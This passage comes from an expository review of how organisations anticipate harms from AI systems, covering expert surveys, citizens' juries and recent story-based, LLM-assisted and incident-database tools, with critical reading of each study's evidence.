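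In 1999 Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments on Delphi. Its final answers were more accurate than a simple average of separate answers in 12 of 16 comparisons, and more accurate than those of ordinary discussion groups in five of eight. But a method that estimates quantities accurately may not be good at finding new dangers. The survey by Saeri and colleagues used a form of Delphi with a fixed list, which made it better suited to ranking risks than discovering them. To find missing harms, organisers need to ask an open question in the first round. They should also keep unusual answers in later rounds, because an expert who sees that nobody else named a harm may drop it.

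In 2024, the United Nations' advisory body on AI ran a simpler survey of 348 experts from 68 countries, including many countries with little say in how companies develop AI. The UN General Assembly created an international scientific panel on AI the following year, but the advisory body had proposed something similar before the survey.

Even experts from 68 countries may have similar jobs and incomes. Citizens' panels bring in people who might experience the harms themselves. Organisers invite people at random and choose a group that resembles the population in age, sex and other respects. Members hear from specialists with different views, question them, discuss the evidence in small groups and write recommendations.

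In 2019 Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, helped run two citizens' juries of 18 people each. Over five days, each jury considered whether AI systems should have to explain their decisions even if this made them less accurate. The jurors mostly preferred accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidney donors with patients, but cared more about explanations in recruitment and criminal justice. The organisers had chosen the problem, but the jurors' views influenced guidance that the regulator published in 2020, which tells organisations to consider the setting when they explain a decision.

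In 2024, Taiwan's government sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers, and about 450 people then met online to discuss false information, including fraudulent advertisements with faked celebrities. Many of them wanted online platforms to verify advertisers and share responsibility for losses. Parliament passed a law with similar requirements within months. Here too, the harm was already well known, and the public mainly helped shape the remedy.

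### Who is in the room

The seven people who assessed the imaginary tutor included no pupils, parents or teaching assistants. Empathy mapping, which Govers and colleagues also describe, is one way to compensate. The group chooses someone the system affects and writes down what that person sees, hears, says, does, thinks and feels. But a software engineer who imagines being a 12-year-old with dyslexia is still guessing, and will probably draw on whatever examples come to mind. Asking a few pupils with dyslexia would be more reliable.

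Open invitations leave people out in a different way. The volunteers who worked with Abercrombie and colleagues came from many countries and professions, but they all had time for regular unpaid meetings and enough interest in AI to answer the call. Choosing members by lottery reduces this problem, but a small group can still leave people out. If 2% of a population has a particular disability, a randomly chosen jury of 18 has a 70% chance of including nobody who has it (0.98^18), and even a panel of 60 has a 30% chance.

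Organisers can reserve places for people a system is likely to harm, if they can identify those people. Job applicants rejected by the same software at every firm would be valuable members of a panel on hiring, but few of them know this happened.

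## Stories, past incidents and software as aids to imagining harms

A team that can't find anyone harmed by an AI system can at least read a story about such a person. Researchers have recently built several tools that use stories, past incidents or a language model's suggestions to help people think of harms. They have tested these tools mostly on small groups of students and computing professionals.

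### Stories about health software

In *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 45 people, most with a background in computing, to describe at least two good and two bad uses of an AI system.

A language model produced the stories by first writing scenarios in which a health product causes harm. It then acted out each scene, playing the people involved and working out how the software and surroundings would respond, and cut the result to about five sentences. In one story, software labels a construction worker as being at high risk of diabetes because he takes few steps each day. He explains that his job is strenuous, but his doctor trusts the software and orders unnecessary tests.

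One group of 15 people did the task after a short tutorial. A second group also read one good and one bad story about an AI system. A third had a discussion of about 15 minutes, based on the stories, with experts simulated by a language model. Two coders then sorted the harms people described into 17 kinds.

| | No stories | Stories only | Stories and discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms described | 62 | 69 | 68 |
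| Kinds of harm, out of 17 | 7 | 10 | 17 |
| Share in the three commonest kinds | 79% | 61% | 43% |
| Shannon entropy | 2.33 | 2.93 | 3.70 |

According to the paper's summary, 79.1% of the answers from people without stories concerned privacy and well-being. But that figure also includes answers about losing a service or benefit, and privacy and well-being alone made up about 55%.

Shannon entropy measures how evenly the answers are spread. If *p* is the share of answers in each kind of harm, the entropy is

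H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Raising 2 to the power H gives the number of equally common kinds that would produce the same spread of answers. That number was 5 for the group without stories, 7.6 for people who only read stories, and 13 for those who also joined a discussion.

This is a large difference, but the evidence for it is weaker than the paper's statistics suggest. The test statistics run into the hundreds, which is too high for a sample of 45 people. Zhao and colleagues appear to have treated computer-generated resamples of the same answers as new data. The two coders also agreed only moderately on how to classify harms, and three of the 17 kinds of harm are based on a single answer each.

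During the discussion, the software also offered hints about bias, misuse and settings where a product might not fit, so some of the extra variety in harms may have come from those hints rather than from storytelling. Reading stories without the discussion is a better test of storytelling, and it led people to imagine three more kinds of harm.

### Suggestions from language models

A language model can also suggest harms directly while a team is talking. Govers and colleagues built an assistant into an online whiteboard. An early version posted unprompted ideas every few minutes, and one participant called it "patronising". The final version responded only when asked, and could give a hint, develop an idea, group the team's notes or find related cases in the AI Incident Database.

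They tested it with 54 people in ten workshops. Six teams considered a companion chatbot, using the Futures Wheel, empathy mapping or, as a control, a blank board. For each method, one team had the assistant and one did not. The other four teams considered software for allocating donated kidneys and used only the two structured methods. Five specialists scored the ideas.

For the chatbot, teams with the assistant produced 48% more ideas, counting risks, benefits and remedies together. The increase was smaller for risks (96, compared with 80 for the other teams) than for benefits (68, compared with 29). The specialists rated the assisted teams' risks somewhat more plausible, at 3.86 out of 5 compared with 3.56, but hardly any more novel. For the kidney software, the assisted teams listed 46 risks and the other teams 42, and the assisted teams' risks were more specific to that product.

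Govers and colleagues also report that the structured methods clearly did better than the blank board. But only two teams used the blank board, so one unusually quiet team could account for much of the difference.

Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026), in *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, used language models before the meeting instead, to give a team some risks to start from. Their method has three steps:

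1. AI agents play people with a stake in the product, such as a developer, a user and a regulator. Each agent names other people who affect the product or might be affected by it, and the program adds agents for them.
2. The program links the agents in a network made up of close groups with a few connections between them. Each agent reads the risks that certain neighbours have named, then adds its own.
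3. The program ranks the risks, favouring those from agents that connect otherwise separate groups. A parent, for instance, may connect a child's home life with school and technology.

Forty young people, mostly from non-Western backgrounds and nearly all frequent chatbot users, then worked in 11 teams with the Futures Wheel. Six teams started from the agents' list of risks, and five from an equally long list that AI practitioners had produced in earlier workshops.

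Teams with the agents' list named an average of 21.1 risks, compared with 15.6 for the other teams. Both groups averaged 5.2 immediate consequences, so the whole difference came from later effects. Teams with the list named more than twice as many socioeconomic and environmental harms (5.6 compared with 2.4) but slightly fewer privacy and security harms.

These results suggest that the starting list matters, but because every team began with one, it's unclear whether the practitioners' list held people back, the agents' list helped them, or both. With only 11 teams, a few talkative people could also have shifted the averages.

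### From known biases and past incidents to new harms

In *ECHO*, Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025) start from a fault in the software and ask whom it might hurt. They wrote 40 short scenarios by combining five kinds of bias, two uses of AI (hiring and diagnosing disease) and four affected parties. One kind of bias, for example, occurs when the training data leave out part of the population. The affected parties in hiring were applicants, marginalised groups of applicants, the developer and the company.

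The participants were 251 students, mostly in computer science, who had attended a one-hour lecture on bias and harm. Each read two scenarios and chose up to two harms per scenario from a list. ChatGPT answered the same questions. The researchers combined the answers in a table with a row for each affected party and a column for each bias. For example, when developers had tested hiring software on unrepresentative data, 72% of answers about applicants included a lost opportunity.

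A design team could use this table to see which harms people associate with a particular flaw. But Tantalaki and colleagues had no comparison group that worked without the tool. They also set the limit of two answers partly to capture the most salient harms, so the study measures which harms stand out to people more than the range they can imagine. The list also left out harms to society as a whole, such as environmental damage, because they are hard to trace to one decision about the software.

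AHA!, a 2023 tool, uses a language model to write examples of how failures in a planned system could hurt different people. Farsight, a 2024 tool for developers writing instructions for a language model, finds reports of past incidents that resemble those instructions. It also suggests uses, affected people and harms, which the developer can edit.

A similar description doesn't guarantee that an incident is relevant. Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026), in *RiskLens*, therefore compare products and incidents by their features as well as their wording. Their collection has 2,034 incidents and 10,443 products. For each one, a language model records eight features, including the technology, the industry and the intended users. The program then scores each incident for a product:

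score = σ(β₁*m*₁ + … + β₈*m*₈ + β*s* + *b*)

Each *m* is 1 if a feature matches and 0 if it doesn't, *s* is the similarity of the two descriptions, the β values are weights, *b* is a constant, and σ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. The user sees the five highest-scoring incidents, along with risk ratings, possible remedies and a scenario of how something similar could happen to the new product.

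For a digital wallet that stores receipts, a search by wording alone returned a dispute over the images used to train Adobe's image generator. RiskLens returned a case in which users of a chatbot service could see other people's private conversations. That case comes from a different industry, but a wallet could fail in the same way.

Tang and colleagues report that RiskLens gave the more relevant incident in 86.2% of comparisons with the simpler search. The comparisons were judged by GPT-4o, the language model that had also supplied the relevance ratings used to train RiskLens. In a sample of 50 comparisons, its choices matched those of one of the researchers 86% of the time. The researchers later added 13 features that users had asked for, such as existing safeguards and vulnerable groups, and RiskLens's score rose to 91.4%. They had also changed the judging criteria, so the rise doesn't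 show that the suggestions got better. Neither score measures whether anyone thought of more harms.

The evidence on that point comes from 21 people with experience of AI, who drew a diagram of how they would assess a product's risks, used RiskLens, then revised the diagram. They rated their revised plans higher on all 11 qualities they were asked about, and said they had considered a broader range of risks. But there was no control group, and another hour spent thinking about the same product might also have improved their plans.

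### What counts as success

The researchers chose different measures of success, so their results can't be ranked against one another.

| Study | Number of harms | Variety | Novelty | Plausibility | Later action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Counted | Main measure | No | No | No |
| Govers and colleagues | Counted | No | Specialists' ratings | Specialists' ratings | No |
| Zhou and colleagues, workshops | Counted | Counts by category | No | No | No |
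| Tantalaki and colleagues | No | No | No | No | No |
| Tang and colleagues, user study | No | Participants' own ratings | Participants' own ratings | No | No |

Counting harms can miss the most important change, which is in their variety. In the story trial, all three groups described similar numbers of harms, but the variety differed greatly. A team could also raise its count by dividing one privacy problem into six.

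Measures of variety depend on how the researchers divide up the harms. Five of the 17 kinds in the story trial concern how software represents social groups, such as stereotyping them or leaving them out, so a participant who wrote a lot about prejudice could cover several kinds. The paper's fuller list of harms includes environmental damage and job losses from automation, but neither appears among the 17 kinds in the results, either because nobody mentioned them or because the coders weren't looking for them.

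Selecting risks for novelty can also turn up different harms than selecting them for overall quality. When Zhou and colleagues ranked the agents' risks by how well connected each agent was, the risks scored best on a combined measure that included plausibility and severity. When they favoured agents that connected separate groups, the risks were the most novel. A company with a week before launch might reasonably prefer the first ranking, while a government looking decades ahead might prefer the second.

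None of these measures shows whether people identified harms that later happened. Researchers could test this by taking products whose problems are now known and giving participants only the information available before release. The products would need to be obscure, because participants might remember a famous failure.

### Whether the tools narrow the search

Past incidents may anchor people on known harms. One RiskLens user first listed bias, misinformation and job losses by intuition, then read the incidents and thought "these are real cases, so I should adjust my scores". Adjusting them is sensible if the incidents provide new evidence about the product. But incident records over-represent cases that are easy to report, so a tool that draws on them will rarely suggest slow harms.

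The trials don't measure how strong this anchoring is, because none compared people who saw incidents with people who didn't. The car experiment, in which people neglected faults missing from a diagram, gives reason to expect some anchoring. As with a taxonomy, teams can reduce it by writing their own lists before they look at past incidents.

Language models may also repeat what people already discuss a lot. Govers and colleagues noticed that their assistant mostly suggested risks arising from what the model could or couldn't do, while people thought more about long-term effects and whole systems. Zhou and colleagues' agent networks scored about 1.1 points higher than a single model on a five-point scale for novelty. However, the researchers scored only risks that people in earlier workshops had also named, so this doesn't show that the agents could find a harm those people had missed. The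 workshop participants had named 244 risks, and the researchers found a match for only 108 in the software's output.

The specialists judged that one of the agents' most novel risks was that people might rely on a chatbot so much that their social lives suffer. Earlier research had described this harm, and people in Pew's open-ended survey had raised a similar worry. Specialists may rate a harm as novel because it is missing from technical checklists, even if many parents already worry about it.

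In the workshops with a software assistant, participants got fewer than a quarter of their ideas directly from it, and teams often wanted to list their own first. But one participant said that under time pressure people became "less critical of what the tool said". A better test is whether people can do more after they stop using the tool. Farsight's developers reported in 2024 that people who had used it were better at identifying harms on their own.

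Another way to avoid dependence is to leave AI out of this part of the work. *Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit to Support Reflective Juxtaposition of Values* (Sinlapanuntakul, Moon and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach with 24 cards that prompt designers to weigh values against possible harms. The researchers surveyed 30 designers and interviewed 12, who found the cards useful, but this doesn't show whether the cards helped them find more harms.

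After discussing the chatbot, members of teams that used the assistant were also less anxious than the others and more willing to recommend the chatbot to a friend or relative. Govers and colleagues treat this as an improvement. It may be one if the teams had found good remedies, but a tool for finding risks could also give people false confidence. The assisted teams had listed many more benefits, which may explain part of the assistant's effect.

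A vivid story might replace one salient harm with another. The story trial shows some signs of this. The instructions for generating scenarios asked for examples of stereotyped predictions and neglect of people's cultural background. Harms from how software represents social groups made up about 17% of answers from people who read the stories, compared with 3% from those who didn't. Readers may have learned to look for a neglected harm, or they may have repeated what they had just read.

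Researchers could separate these explanations by giving some readers a story about prejudice and others a story about a rise in electricity use. If each group mostly added the harm in its own story, the stories would be working as reminders. If both groups also named harms that appeared in neither story, the stories would have helped them think of a wider range of harms. The researchers should also ask readers how likely each harm seems, because Sherman's experiment on imagining a disease suggests that imagining something easy to picture can make it seem more probable.

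### Officials and later decisions

None of these trials set out to recruit policymakers. The workshops with an AI assistant included at least one policy worker, who suggested that chatbots should need approval, as medicines do. Zhou and colleagues used risks from practitioners, some of whom represented civil society, but most worked in companies or research or were students.

Zhao and colleagues measured only what people wrote in one session, and the RiskLens study also ended after a single session, so it is unknown whether any of these tools has led a company to change a product or an official to change a rule. A longer list of harms could easily have no effect if the people who write it have no budget or authority to act on it.

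A government could test this by randomly choosing half of the teams that buy software for its departments to use one of the tools before they sign a contract. Researchers could then compare the safeguards in the two groups' contracts, and later the complaints and failures. They would need to read the complaints carefully, because a contract that made problems easier to report could increase complaints even if the software did less harm.
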